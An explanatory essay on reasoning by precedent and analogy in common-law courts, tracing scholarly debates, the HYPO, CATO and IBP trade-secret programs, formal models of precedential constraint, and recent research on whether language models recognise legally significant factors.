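# Can language models be trusted to reason by analogy across legal precedents?

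## What reasoning from earlier cases involves

Reasoning from earlier cases means deciding a legal dispute by comparing it with disputes that courts have already decided. Most legal systems do this to some extent, but it matters most in common-law countries such as England and the United States, where judges developed whole fields of law, including contract and trusts, with little help from statutes. Lawyers there argue from precedent when they claim that an earlier court has already answered the same question, so the later court must give the same answer. They argue from analogy when they claim that an earlier court answered a similar question, which gives the later court a reason to answer this one the same way.

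Lawyers and some judges now ask language models such questions. These models are computer programs that write text in reply to a request, and they can produce an argument from precedent in seconds, in good legal prose and with case names. Judging the argument takes some knowledge of how courts use earlier cases, and of a long dispute among legal scholars over whether analogy is a form of reasoning at all.

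### Holding, following and distinguishing

A precedent is a decided case that later courts must follow or take into account. Precedents come from disputes about the law, and in most cases the parties disagree only about what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* (Lamond, 2006) divides the typical judgment into five parts: the facts, the disputed question of law, the reasoning, the ruling that answers the question, and the result, meaning who won. Later courts must respect the ruling, which lawyers call the holding or *ratio decidendi*. Other remarks the judges make about the law are *obiter dicta* and are not binding.

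Lamond's running example concerns a trustee, a person who holds property for someone else's benefit. The trustee wrongly gives some of the property to a third person, and the beneficiary sues that person to get it back. The beneficiary relies on the facts that the recipient received (i) trust property (ii) in breach of trust and (iii) without paying for it. The recipient answers that the trustee (iv) had good title to the property and (v) had the legal power to transfer it, and that the recipient (vi) acted in good faith, without knowing of the breach. If the court finds for the beneficiary, its holding is roughly that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust, without paying, must give it back. The holding does not mention facts (iv) to (vi), but they still matter because the court considered them and found them insufficient to defeat the claim.

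In a second case, the recipient also paid nothing, but (vii) she relied on the gift by using the property as security for a loan. Her case falls within the holding, but the second court may still let her keep the property by ruling that a recipient who meets (i) to (iii) need not return it if she has also relied on the gift to her disadvantage. This is called distinguishing, which means declining to follow a precedent because the new case differs in a way that matters.

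This freedom is limited because the new ruling must keep every element of the old holding, add at least one more, and still produce the old result on the old facts. The second court cannot excuse the recipient for acting in good faith, because the first recipient did too, and excusing the second for that reason would imply that the first court was wrong. By the same logic, a new case that is at least as strong for the winning side as the precedent must come out the same way. Researchers who build computer models of precedent call this rule *a fortiori* constraint.

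A court that thinks the precedent mistaken must still follow or distinguish it, unless the court has the power to overrule it, which deprives the earlier decision of its force. Lower courts cannot overrule higher ones. Lamond points out in the notes to the encyclopedia entry that even the House of Lords, the United Kingdom's highest court until 2009, could not overrule its own decisions until 1966. Decisions from outside a court's own hierarchy, such as those from another American state, are merely persuasive, meaning that a judge who finds their reasoning good may adopt it but doesn't have to. Lamond explains the difference by saying that a binding precedent makes something the law, whereas persuasive decisions give a judge grounds for believing that it is.

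### The snail in the ginger beer

The holding in the trust example is clear because Lamond wrote it out, which judges rarely do. Their opinions are long and discursive, and even when a court sums up its ruling in one sentence, later courts need not follow the wording. Whoever applies the case therefore has to work out how broadly to describe the facts that mattered. The standard illustration is the House of Lords' *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932).

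On August 26, 1928, May Donoghue drank ginger beer that a friend had bought for her. She alleged that the bottle contained the decomposed remains of a snail, which nobody could have seen until most of the drink was gone, and that she suffered shock and severe gastroenteritis. She sued the manufacturer, with whom she had no contract. The House of Lords took her allegations as true to decide whether the manufacturer would be liable for its carelessness if she proved them. Three of the five judges thought it would. She never proved that there was a snail, because Stevenson, the manufacturer, died soon afterwards and his executors settled without a trial, according to the Insurance Institute of London's lecture handout *Donoghue v Stevenson*.

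What a case is authority for depends on how generally its facts are described. The ginger beer in Donoghue v Stevenson (1932) was a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, and a thing that can injure people if its maker is careless. Each description is true, and each gives a different holding. If the case is about beverages, it doesn't cover a contaminated pie. If it is about consumables, it covers the pie but not a car with a defective wheel. On the broadest reading it covers both, along with many things nobody had thought of in 1932. An old lawyers' joke, attributed to the legal scholar R. F. V. Heuston, gives the narrowest reading, that the case only forbids selling Scottish women opaque ginger-beer bottles with dead snails inside.

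Lawyers call this the problem of the level of generality. Later courts settled some of it. In a 2014 lecture, James Edelman, then a judge of the Supreme Court of Western Australia, traced a classic statement of the holding to a different court, the Privy Council in London, a little more than three years after the decision. The case before the Privy Council concerned a man who got a skin disease from woollen underwear, so the holding can hardly have been limited to drinks.

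Under the court's reasoning, the buyer's nationality is irrelevant to why a manufacturer should take care, but the opaque glass matters because neither the shopkeeper nor the drinker could inspect the contents. Two cases are relevantly similar when they share the features on which the reason for the earlier decision depends. Other similarities and differences do not count, however many there are. In *Reasoning by Precedent*, Katharina Stevens (2018) imagines a cruel parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room and punishes the other for the same thing. The parent denies any inconsistency because one of the children has a missing tooth.

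### The same case and a similar case

Following a precedent and arguing by analogy both involve comparing facts and can look alike in writing, but only a precedent can bind a judge. In *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) Is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* (2008), Schauer criticizes psychologists for confusing the two. A person reasoning by analogy chooses a source from many candidates because it helps them make the best decision now. A judge has to apply a binding precedent without having chosen it, even if they think it is wrong.

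Courts reason by analogy when a new case falls outside the holding of every earlier one. No earlier decision then binds the court, but the reason for one may still apply to the new facts. In Lamond's example, a rule says that a woman has not consented to sex if the man deceived her by impersonating her husband, and the question is whether the rule extends to a man who impersonates her boyfriend. The answer depends on the reason for the rule, since the two situations are equally similar whatever that reason is. If the rule exists because physical intimacy is something she chose to share with one particular person, it extends to the boyfriend case. If it exists because the deception led her into adultery, an act different in kind from the one she agreed to, it does not.

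Analogies also vary in strength. English courts have treated consent to decorative branding much like consent to tattooing, which is a close comparison. The analogy between boxing and sadomasochistic injury is remote, even though both involve deliberate harm. Whether two things are alike depends on the issue being decided. A knife is like a gun if the issue is weapons and like a teaspoon if the issue is cutlery.

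A court must treat a binding precedent as correct within its scope, but it need not extend a rule whose rationale it finds unconvincing, so extending a precedent is not simply the reverse of distinguishing one. For example, the common law long held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. By the twentieth century the rule looked increasingly indefensible, and nobody proposed extending it by analogy to unmarried couples who lived together.

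Lamond's best argument for letting old cases influence new ones, even if some were wrongly decided, is that it makes decisions replicable. Other people who know the materials and the legal culture can work out how a court is likely to decide and plan around it. That benefit depends on judges agreeing, at least roughly, about which reasons matter.

### Is analogy reasoning at all?

Edward Levi gave the classic description of reasoning from earlier cases, which he called reasoning by example, in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). A judge sees a similarity between two cases, announces the rule inherent in the first, and applies that rule to the second. The outcome depends almost entirely on the first step, but Levi offers little help with it and, as Stevens notes, leaves each judge to determine what is similar.

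Sceptics argue that resemblance alone cannot decide a case. Any two things are alike in countless ways, as a green hat and a green truck are both green, so something has to pick out the likenesses that matter, and the sceptics say this is a rule or a policy. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (Schauer and Spellman, 2017) illustrates the argument with a 1914 California decision that held the owner of an elevator to the exacting standard of care the law demands of railways and other "common carriers". A note in the *Yale Law Journal* called the analogy evident, since the passengers of both entrust their lives to whoever runs the machinery. To a sceptic, the note's writer has stated a policy that people who carry others must take the greatest care of them, and this policy decides the case without any help from the likeness between elevators and trains. The court's own opinion discussed earlier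 cases at length but never explained what elevators and trains had in common, so it presented a choice about who should bear a risk as if it were an observation.

Alexander, in *Bad Beginnings* (1996), goes further and denies that analogical reasoning exists in law. Alexander argues that a court can justify a decision only by moral argument or by deducing it from a rule that some authority has laid down. Moral argument also uses examples, but a person reasoning morally may change her mind about an example when it clashes with a principle she is sure of. A judge reasoning by analogy must accept earlier decisions even if they were wrong, and a principle made to fit mistaken decisions will carry their mistakes into the next case. Alexander accepts that precedents bind, but holds that they do so through the rules they state.

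That position cannot accommodate distinguishing, as Alexander and Emily Sherwin later accepted, so they think courts should give up the practice. In *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, Rigoni (2014) thinks that the sceptics' objections apply equally to their own theory, because a judge who extracts a rule from a rambling opinion also has to choose among many possible readings. Given the snail case, this seems a fair objection. Sherwin had granted in 2006 that searching for analogies gives a judge a wider view of what a proposed rule might do, even if analogy has no other defence.

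Two defenders of analogical reasoning tried to supply the structure that Levi left out. Sunstein (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning*, sets out five steps: the earlier case has certain features; the new case shares some of them; the law treated the earlier case in a certain way; a principle explains that treatment; and the new case falls under the same principle. Sunstein calls the fourth step the hardest. Sunstein values the method because judges who would never agree about the foundations of justice can often agree on a modest principle covering the cases in front of them.

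*Exemplary Reasoning* (Brewer, 1996) gives the more exact account. A judge in doubt guesses at a rule that would sort the earlier cases, tests it against the reasons that might justify such a rule, revises one or the other until they fit, and then applies the result. The guess takes some imagination, and the rest is ordinary logic. Brewer shows that distinguishing a precedent works the same way, using *Mills v. Wyman*, a Massachusetts case in which a father promised to repay a stranger who had already nursed the father's gravely ill son, then broke the promise. The common law enforces a promise only if the other side gives something in return for it, and past favours do not count. Several earlier opinions had nonetheless stated that a moral obligation was enough.

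Chief Judge Parker agreed that the father had a moral obligation. But in each of the earlier cases, the promisor had once owed a legally valid debt that the law had later wiped out, for example through a discharge in bankruptcy or a time limit on claims. The father had never owed the stranger such a debt. Parker therefore narrowed the rule so that a moral obligation supports a promise only where there was once a valid legal obligation. In Brewer's notation, F is the moral obligation, G is the extinguished debt, and H is an enforceable promise. H requires both F and G. The earlier cases have both, but the father's case has only F, so his promise is not enforceable.

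Schauer and Spellman take a position between the two camps. They agree with the sceptics that every analogy depends on some principle, but they cite psychological research indicating that people move from one particular to another without consciously retrieving that principle, much as a chess player finds a move. Legal training supplies these principles. Few laypeople would connect a snail with a car, but a lawyer who knows the law of negligence sees at once that a car buyer cannot inspect the car's workings, just as Mrs Donoghue could not see into the bottle. The skill seems to be specific to a field. People who solve a problem in one field do poorly at recognising a similar one in another, and a study of law students found no significant effect of their legal education on verbal reasoning, including analogies. The dispute remains open, and Rigoni's later *AARM Wrestling* (2021) argues that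 the choice between theories depends on what the theorist wants a theory for.

### What each view implies for a machine

A language model learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of "Once upon a", which the model will probably complete with "time". Developers then train the model further to make its answers useful and less harmful. A reasoning model is a language model also trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Either kind can be combined with retrieval, in which software fetches documents from a database, such as the full text of judgments, and adds them to the model's input before it answers.

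Caputo compares a language model's training data to a judge's precedents, since both are past patterns that constrain a new answer. The comparison is suggestive, but it leaves out the rank of courts. One supreme court decision outweighs a hundred trial court decisions, and a single overruling can end the authority of a case that courts have cited for decades. A model's predictions tend to follow whatever its training text repeats most, whichever court it came from.

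On Brewer's or Sunstein's view, a machine has to find the principle and show that it justifies the comparison. The form of the argument proves little, because Brewer's notation would let a program fill in G with some other fact, such as that the earlier debtors were all merchants and the father was not. The result would read just like Parker's argument, but it would be worthless unless somebody could explain why being a merchant matters.

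Sunstein (2001), in *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, made reasoning from earlier cases the test for the AI programs of that time. In one example, an airline fires a copilot who refuses to fly a plane that he believes is unsafe. Courts in the state normally let employers fire people for any reason. They have made exceptions for workers who refused to commit a crime, claimed compensation for injuries or helped the police, but not for a worker who reported a bank's possible violations to a credit bureau. Sunstein offers two principles that fit all of these decisions. Under one, an employer may never fire someone for reasonably judging that an act is necessary to save lives, so the copilot wins. Under the other, an employer may always fire someone who disobeys a reasonable, job-related order that involves no crime, so the copilot loses. The choice between them depends partly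 on whether giving copilots a veto makes flying safer, so counting the features that the cases share cannot settle it.

Sunstein's answer to whether a computer could reason by analogy was "Not yet", though he allowed that later programs might propose competing principles and give grounds for choosing among them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019) were more pessimistic in *Reasoning with Legal Cases*. They expected machine analogy on novel situations to remain infeasible because it would need a comprehensive model of common-sense knowledge. When asked, today's language models will generate rival principles for the copilot's case and arguments for either one. This answers the objection that a program cannot produce principles, but it remains unclear whether the principle a model states is what produced its answer.

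If Alexander and Sherwin are right, a machine that imitates analogical argument is imitating something that contributes nothing to the decision. A lawyer should then ignore the comparison, and identify and check the rule or policy the answer rests on. The sceptics' worry that a judge's analogy can hide a policy choice also becomes more pressing with a machine, because a judge is at least an identifiable official whom a higher court can correct.

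Schauer and Spellman's account is the most favorable to machines. If lawyers themselves move directly from case to case by trained perception, a model's inability to report the principle it actually used would not by itself disqualify it. There would still have to be evidence that it picks out the similarities that good lawyers pick out. And if the human skill is specific to each area of law, a model's good results in contract law are weak evidence of how it would do in admiralty law.

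### Four questions for any cited case

Checking a legal argument does not require settling these disputes. An argument that relies on an earlier case has to hold up under the same four questions whether a lawyer or a machine wrote it.

Reasoning from an earlier case requires checking that the case exists and is still good law. A language model can produce a plausible name for a case that no court ever decided, and a real case can be overruled. In 2017, Schauer and Spellman used as their example of a settled question whether American states may outlaw all abortions, which the Supreme Court had ruled in *Roe v. Wade* (1973) that they may not. That was correct until 2022, when the Court overruled *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The majority, in words that Caputo quotes, called adherence to precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command". Decades of text written before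 2022 still describe *Roe* as the law.

An argument from precedent can misstate what the earlier case decided. *Donoghue* concerns careless manufacturers, so a lawyer who cites it to show that manufacturers must pay for every injury, however careful they were, misrepresents it. Even an accurate quotation can mislead. The sweeping sentences about moral obligation that confronted Parker were in the earlier opinions, but anyone who quoted them word for word would still have overstated what those courts decided. To check whether a case supports an argument, somebody has to read the judgment and separate the holding from the rest.

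Whether an earlier case is relevantly similar depends on the reason for its decision and whether that reason applies to the new facts, so a database is little help in judging similarity. A comparison is a false analogy if it relies on shared features that are irrelevant to that reason, or ignores a difference that stops the reason from applying, no matter how many features the two cases share.

A model must give a precedent the right weight. A binding precedent should change the result for a judge who would otherwise have decided the other way, while a remote analogy from another country should have much less influence. Weight is the hardest of the four to check from a single answer, since a model may cite the correct case, describe it accurately, and still reach the conclusion it would have reached without it. The test is to remove the precedent or reverse its outcome and see whether the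 answer changes.

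## HYPO and CATO: programs that argued from trade-secret cases

Researchers were writing programs that compared legal cases decades before language models existed. The best known is HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and her doctoral student Kevin Ashley developed at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s. A user entered the facts of a dispute, and HYPO looked up earlier cases and set out how each side could argue from them. *HYPO's legacy* (Bench-Capon, 2017) surveys thirty years of programs and theories that grew out of it. These programs could not read a judgment, but their developers had to write down, step by step, what makes one case a good comparison for another.

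HYPO covered only American trade-secret law. A trade secret is business information, such as a formula or a machine design, that is valuable because competitors do not have it. A company that sues over a stolen secret must show that it made reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, and that the defendant either used it in breach of confidence or obtained it by improper means such as bribery or deception. Defendants usually answer that the information was available from legitimate sources or that they developed it themselves.

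### Dimensions

Ordinary resemblance is a poor guide to which cases belong together. In a line of decisions that Levi discussed, courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car. Bench-Capon explains that they are similar because all were dangerous but did not look it. A program that matched cases by their raw facts would not have grouped them.

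Ashley and Rissland therefore had HYPO compare cases by what they called dimensions. A dimension is a respect in which a case can be stronger or weaker for one side, taken from a line of past decisions. Ashley and Rissland (1987), in *Compare and Contrast*, give the example of disclosure. The more outsiders a company has told its secret, the weaker its claim to have one. For each dimension, the program stored the conditions under which it applied, the fact that determined a case's position on it (here, the number of outsiders told), and which side a change in that fact favored.

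Most of HYPO's thirteen dimensions were yes-or-no. One of the few true scales ranked a company's security measures in eight steps, from minimal precautions to nondisclosure agreements with employees. Some dimensions could favor only one side. For example, a bribe to the plaintiff's employee helps the plaintiff, but the absence of a bribe does not help the defendant.

Given a new dispute, HYPO first listed the dimensions that applied and the near misses, for which only some of the conditions held. It then retrieved all stored cases that shared at least one of these dimensions and ranked them by how "on point" they were. One precedent was more on point than another if it shared with the new case every dimension the other shared, and at least one more.

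This test is stricter than counting shared dimensions. In Bench-Capon's example, *USM Corp. v. Marson Fastener Corp.*, a dispute over blind rivets, one precedent shares three dimensions with the new case and another shares two. Neither outranks the other, because the two are not a subset of the three. Counting would favor the first precedent, but only by assuming that every dimension matters equally, which nothing in trade-secret law supports. HYPO left such cases unranked, and each could support a separate argument. A lawyer looking for a case to cite would choose one that was decided for their side and that no opposing case outranked.

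HYPO did not use statistics to rank cases, and it had too few cases to do so reliably. It had 33, most of which used no more than four or five dimensions, while fitting a boundary between winning and losing cases in thirteen dimensions would take hundreds or thousands. Lawyers do not reason statistically either, and Ashley and Rissland wanted a model of how lawyers argue.

### An argument in three steps

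Ashley and Rissland illustrate the program with *Crown Industries v. Kawneer*, a 1971 federal case from Illinois. Crown had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic door openers, and accused Kawneer of using its secrets to build a competing one. But Crown had sold and installed its power packs in five stores and told a third party about the design, which a Crown employee had also discussed with Kawneer. Only the disclosure dimension applied fully to the case.

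HYPO produced an argument for Kawneer, a reply for Crown and a rebuttal for Kawneer:

1. **Cite a case.** Kawneer should win because the defendants won in two earlier cases, *Midland-Ross v. Sunbeam* and *Midland-Ross v. Yokana*, where the plaintiff had also disclosed its secrets to outsiders.
2. **Distinguish it, and cite a counterexample.** The plaintiff in *Sunbeam* had told 100 outsiders, and Crown told only a handful. (Ashley and Rissland give the number as five in one place and seven in another.) In *Data General*, moreover, the plaintiff won after telling 6,000.
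3. **Rebut.** The people who learned the secret in *Data General* had agreed to keep it confidential, and nobody had promised Crown anything.

HYPO then varied the facts to create hypotheticals, which gave the program its name. If the outsiders had promised Crown to keep the information secret, *Data General* would share two dimensions with the new case and the *Midland-Ross* cases only one. *Data General* would then be the closest precedent, and the advantage would move to Crown. A lawyer would therefore know to look for evidence of such a promise in the files.

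The judge in the real case also relied on *Sunbeam*, and held that selling the power packs was a public disclosure that defeated the claim. The agreement is encouraging, but a single case chosen to illustrate the program is a weak test.

HYPO did not decide which side should win. It could cite only the 33 cases that Ashley had entered, so it could not invent one, but it could not check whether those cases were still good law. They ranged from 1845 to 1980 and came from several states. The program ignored their dates, their jurisdictions and the rank of the courts, all of which a practising lawyer would have had to consider. Bench-Capon defends this as a reasonable simplification, because law teachers often discuss cases without these details.

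### Factors and the factor hierarchy

Ashley moved to the University of Pittsburgh in 1989 and, with another doctoral student, Vincent Aleven, built CATO, a program for teaching law students to distinguish cases. It used 148 trade-secret cases and replaced dimensions with factors, which are stock fact patterns that favor one side. A factor is either present or absent, and it always favors the same party. There are 26, numbered F1 to F27 with F9 missing, and they divide evenly between plaintiff and defendant. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, list them all with short definitions. These six are enough to follow the rest of this section:

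| Factor | Meaning | Favors | Issue it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | The defendant paid the plaintiff's employee to defect with its information | Plaintiff | Improper means |
| F4 | The defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | Plaintiff | Efforts at secrecy; confidential relationship |
| F6 | The plaintiff took concrete security measures | Plaintiff | Efforts at secrecy |
| F10 | The plaintiff disclosed product information to outsiders | Defendant | Efforts at secrecy |
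| F16 | Others could learn the information by taking the product apart (reverse engineering) | Defendant | Value of the information |
| F26 | The defendant obtained the information by deception | Plaintiff | Improper means |

With this simplification, a company that told a handful of people and a company that told 6,000 both get F10, so Crown's lawyer could no longer distinguish *Sunbeam* by the number of outsiders. Whoever codes the case decides where on a scale the facts stop favoring one side and start favoring the other, and the arguments no longer address that question.

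Comparing two cases then means comparing their lists of factors. If the plaintiff cites a precedent that an earlier plaintiff won, the defendant can use only differences that make the new case weaker for the plaintiff. These are factors favoring the plaintiff that appear only in the precedent, and factors favoring the defendant that appear only in the new case. Students often point to differences that make the new case stronger for the plaintiff, which doesn't help the defendant.

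Even a usable difference between cases may not matter much. To identify the differences that do, Aleven and Ashley built a factor hierarchy, which links each factor to broader legal concerns and, at the top, to five issues: whether the information was valuable, whether its owner tried to keep it secret, whether the parties had a confidential relationship, whether the defendant used the information, and whether the defendant obtained it by improper means.

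Suppose the defendant in the precedent bribed the plaintiff's employee (F2), while the defendant in the new case used deception (F26) but no bribe. The new defendant can cite the missing bribe as a distinction. The plaintiff can downplay the distinction by moving up the hierarchy and arguing that bribery mattered because it was an improper way of getting the information, as deception is. If the new case involves nothing improper, the defendant can emphasize the distinction, because an entire ground for the earlier decision is missing.

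*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026) turns these moves into exact rules. It marks each link in the hierarchy as strong or weak. A factor with only a weak link to a concern stops supporting it if the case also contains an opposing factor with a strong link. A missing factor can be downplayed if some other factor in the new case still supports one of the same concerns, and emphasized if one of its concerns has no support left. A distinction is significant if it can be emphasized but not downplayed.

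A factor may bear on more than one issue, so both moves are sometimes available. For example, a precedent may have a nondisclosure agreement (F4) while the new case has security measures (F6) but no agreement. The plaintiff can argue that it still guarded its secret, and the defendant can argue that nothing in the new case shows a confidential relationship. Under the strict definition this distinction is not significant, but a defence lawyer would press it, and it might win the case if the plaintiff had no evidence of improper means. The definition covers only differences that nobody can explain away, so it leaves out some that could change a judge's mind.

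The hierarchy also leaves some conflicts unresolved. A waiver of confidentiality plainly cancels a nondisclosure agreement, but if a defendant both deceived the plaintiff and took the product apart to see how it worked, the hierarchy does not determine whether the defendant's means were questionable. Bench-Capon notes that the answer may depend on the particular facts, which CATO no longer had.

### Predicting who wins

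HYPO and CATO supplied arguments and left the decision to the user. Brüninghaus and Ashley (2003), in *Predicting the Outcome of Case-Based Legal Arguments*, adapted the approach to forecast results. Their program, Issue-Based Prediction or IBP, joined CATO's five issues into a single formula that they took from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law:

*The plaintiff wins if the information was valuable and its owner tried to keep it secret, and the defendant either used improper means or used the information in breach of a confidential relationship.*

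IBP determined which side the factors and the past cases favored on each issue, and put the answers into the formula. It also treated strong and weak factors differently. Brüninghaus and Ashley called a factor a knock-out if a side's chance of winning with it was at least 80% above that side's usual chance. Deception was a knock-out for the plaintiff, and independent development for the defendant. A factor that increased the chance by less than 20% was weak, such as F16, the possibility of reverse engineering. IBP did not treat an issue as raised if only weak factors bore on it.

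The test set consisted of CATO's 148 cases and 36 new ones. IBP predicted about 92% of the outcomes correctly and gave no answer in one case. (Bench-Capon reports 91.8% of 184 cases in the text, but 170 of 186, or 91.4%, in a table.) The best general-purpose learning program reached 88%. A version of HYPO adapted for prediction reached 68%, mainly because it gave no answer in 50 cases. When it did answer, it was right about 93% of the time. The formula without the past cases scored about 73%, so using the precedents raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points.

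These are strong results, but the task was easier than forecasting a live dispute. People had listed each case's factors by reading its opinion, which the judge wrote after deciding the case. A judge who rules for the plaintiff has reason to emphasize the locked doors and signed agreements and say little about facts that favor the defendant. Ashley and Brüninghaus (2009), in *Automatically Classifying Case Texts and Predicting Outcomes*, acknowledge that they assume opinions are reasonably complete and candid, and that legal scholars disagree about this. Researchers had also used most of the test cases in developing the list of factors.

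### When does a precedent bind?

An accurate forecast does not establish what the law requires of a judge. HYPO could produce arguments for ignoring a precedent, including some that a court has no right to accept. The philosopher John Horty set out to define exactly when a precedent binds a later court.

Horty began from a debate with Alexander, who held that precedents bind only through the rules they state, which leaves no room for distinguishing. Alexander had also described a rival view, the result model, on which a precedent binds only *a fortiori*, meaning only in cases at least as strong for the side that won it. CATO's factors make that constraint precise. A new case is at least as strong for the winning side if it contains every factor that favored that side in the precedent, and no factor for the losing side that the precedent lacked. Horty at first defended the result model against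 Alexander's own view.

Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A Factor-Based Definition of Precedential Constraint*, developed a stronger account, the reason model. In this model, a court's reason for its decision is some subset of the factors favoring the winner, since the winner may not have needed all of them. The court judged that this reason outweighed all the factors on the other side, and later courts must not contradict that judgment.

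Let W be the winner's factors in the precedent, L the loser's factors, and R the reason, which is some or all of W. In the new case, W′ and L′ are the factors for the same two sides.

- Under the result model, the precedent binds if W ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L.
- Under the reason model, the precedent binds if R ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L.

The only difference is that the reason model requires R and the result model requires all of W. Since R is never larger than W, the reason model binds in every case where the result model does, and usually in more.

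Take a precedent in which the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement (F4) and the plaintiff had taken security measures (F6), but competitors could have learned the information by taking the product apart (F16). The plaintiff won, and the court gave the nondisclosure agreement as its reason. So W is {F4, F6}, L is {F16} and R is {F4}. Four new cases then come out as follows:

| Factors in the new case | Result model | Reason model |
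|---|---|---|
| F4, F6, F16, F26 | Plaintiff must win | Plaintiff must win |
| F4, F16 | Court is free | Plaintiff must win |
| F6, F16 | Court is free | Court is free |
| F4, F10, F16 | Court is free | Court is free |

In the top row the new plaintiff has everything the old one had and can also prove deception, so the case is plainly stronger.

The two models give different results in the second row. This plaintiff has a nondisclosure agreement but took no security measures, so the case is weaker than the one the earlier plaintiff won. The result model does not bind courts in weaker cases. Under the reason model, the earlier court held that F4 outweighs F16, and a ruling for the defendant would now mean that F16 outweighs F4. A court cannot hold both, so the plaintiff wins. The missing security measures are a real difference, and a student using CATO would be right to list them as a distinction,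 but the earlier court did not rest its decision on them.

In the third row, the agreement is missing. The earlier court never said that security measures alone would be enough, so neither model constrains the new court.

In the last row, the plaintiff had also disclosed product information to outsiders (F10). No court has yet weighed a nondisclosure agreement against such disclosure, so this court may distinguish the precedent and rule for the defendant, but its reason has to include F10. If it ruled for the defendant merely because the product could be reverse-engineered, it would be holding again that F16 outweighs F4. The second court in the trust case faced the same limit.

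The court's decision also constrains later cases. If the plaintiff wins because of the agreement, F4 outweighs F10 and F16 together, and a later defendant with only those two factors will lose to any plaintiff who has an agreement. If the defendant wins because of the disclosures, F10 outweighs F4. A later plaintiff with both an agreement and security measures could still distinguish that decision, since the court had not considered F6.

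The example works because it stipulates the court's reason. If the court had relied on the agreement and the security measures together, R would equal W and the two models would give the same result in every case. This is why *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as a special kind of reason model. Horty does not explain how to find the reason in a real opinion. Bench-Capon suggests using the holding, which a reader can often find in the text, but the snail case shows that one opinion can have many possible holdings. Once someone has settled what a precedent decided, a court can use the reason model to determine exactly how far it is bound.

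### Gaps and conflicts between precedents

Most possible disputes fall outside both models. With thirteen factors on each side, there are 2¹³, or 8,192, possible sets of factors for the plaintiff and as many for the defendant, so a court might have to weigh any of about 67 million pairs. A single precedent settles many pairs, because a reason that beats F10 and F16 together also beats either one alone. Even so, Bench-Capon thinks settling them all would probably take more cases than courts have ever decided.

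One way to fill the gaps is to ask what purpose each factor serves. Donald Berman and Carole Hafner, critics of HYPO, argued in 1993 that courts that prefer one set of factors to another are expressing a view about the law's purposes, and that such views vary by time and place. Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor later built this into a model in which each factor promotes some social value. The model uses past decisions to work out which values courts have put first, then applies that ranking to combinations of factors that no court has seen. This is close to Sunstein's demand for a principle that explains the earlier cases, but it also has the weakness Sunstein identified, since several rankings may fit the same decisions.

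Precedents can also conflict. Suppose one court ruled for a plaintiff, and another ruled against a plaintiff with a stronger case. A third plaintiff whose case falls between the two in strength must then win under the first precedent and lose under the second. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) points out that neither the result model nor the reason model can handle this. Lawyers routinely deal with such conflicts by asking which court ranks higher and which decision is later, information that HYPO left out.

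Some precedents set out questions for later courts to ask instead of weighing factors. Rigoni's example is *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), where the Supreme Court struck down state payments to religious schools and laid down a three-part test for such laws, which it has since abandoned. Rigoni had to extend Horty's account to cover such precedents.

### What experts had to supply

Sceptics of analogy object that something has to pick out the similarities that matter. For HYPO and CATO, Ashley, Aleven and their colleagues did this by reading the opinions, deciding which facts were legally significant, naming them, and recording which side each favored. The programs then compared the cases well, but the material they worked from already contained most of the legal judgment.

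The coding was slow and involved choices. A court's opinion sometimes describes both the precautions a company took (F6) and the many it neglected (F19, no security measures). For IBP, the coders kept whichever factor the court seemed to emphasize. In *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases*, Brüninghaus and Ashley argued that the work of representing cases by hand had held these systems back. They tried to automate it with a program called SMILE, which looked for factors in short written summaries of cases. SMILE did much worse than the human coders, and when it supplied the factors, IBP's accuracy fell to about 70%.

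Language models have made this part much less work, since they can now identify CATO's factors in a passage of text, but a list of factors is still needed. Blass and Forbus (2023) observe in *Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning* that research of this kind has relied on people to decide what the possible factors are, even where software then finds them in the cases.

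A list made in advance works for a settled field like trade-secret law, which had more than a century of decisions behind it when Ashley began and whose main considerations the *Restatement* had already sorted. Other fields keep acquiring new considerations. American police normally need a warrant to search private property, but in *Carroll v. United States* (1925) the Supreme Court made an exception for cars because they can be driven away while an officer seeks a warrant. The opinion did not discuss privacy as a competing concern. By *South Dakota v. Opperman* (1976), the Court was treating a driver's limited expectation of privacy as part of the analysis.

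*California v. Carney* (1985) concerned a motor home. The justices and lawyers spent much of the oral argument working out what separates a vehicle from a residence, and the decision used several of the considerations they raised. Bench-Capon notes that such factors are rarely treated as present in earlier cases, so a list of factors drawn from the earlier car cases would probably have lacked them.

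## Can language models tell which differences between cases matter?

Language models can find the factors in a judgment, but to compare two cases they must also pick out the differences that should change the result. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested this step on artificial cases, where a program can compute the correct answer, and on real judgments, where lawyers or law students had to grade what the models wrote.

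### Recognizing the facts that count

A model cannot weigh legally significant facts that it does not register. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, published in October 2026, Zhang and Ashley looked for all 26 CATO factors inside three open models that are small by current standards: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. The number in each name is the approximate parameter count in billions.

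As a model processes a passage, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. Zhang and Ashley averaged these numbers over the passage and used them to train a probe, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of the numbers into a score for one factor. Training the probe doesn't change the language model, so if the probe works on new passages, the model's internal state must contain information about the factor.

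Real judgments mix many factors, so Zhang and Ashley had another model write short passages that each expressed only one. One passage for F19 (no security measures) describes a genetics company that keeps its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. Two more models checked the labels, and a human audit of 220 passages confirmed the labels on 217. The collection had 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without, split about evenly between training and testing.

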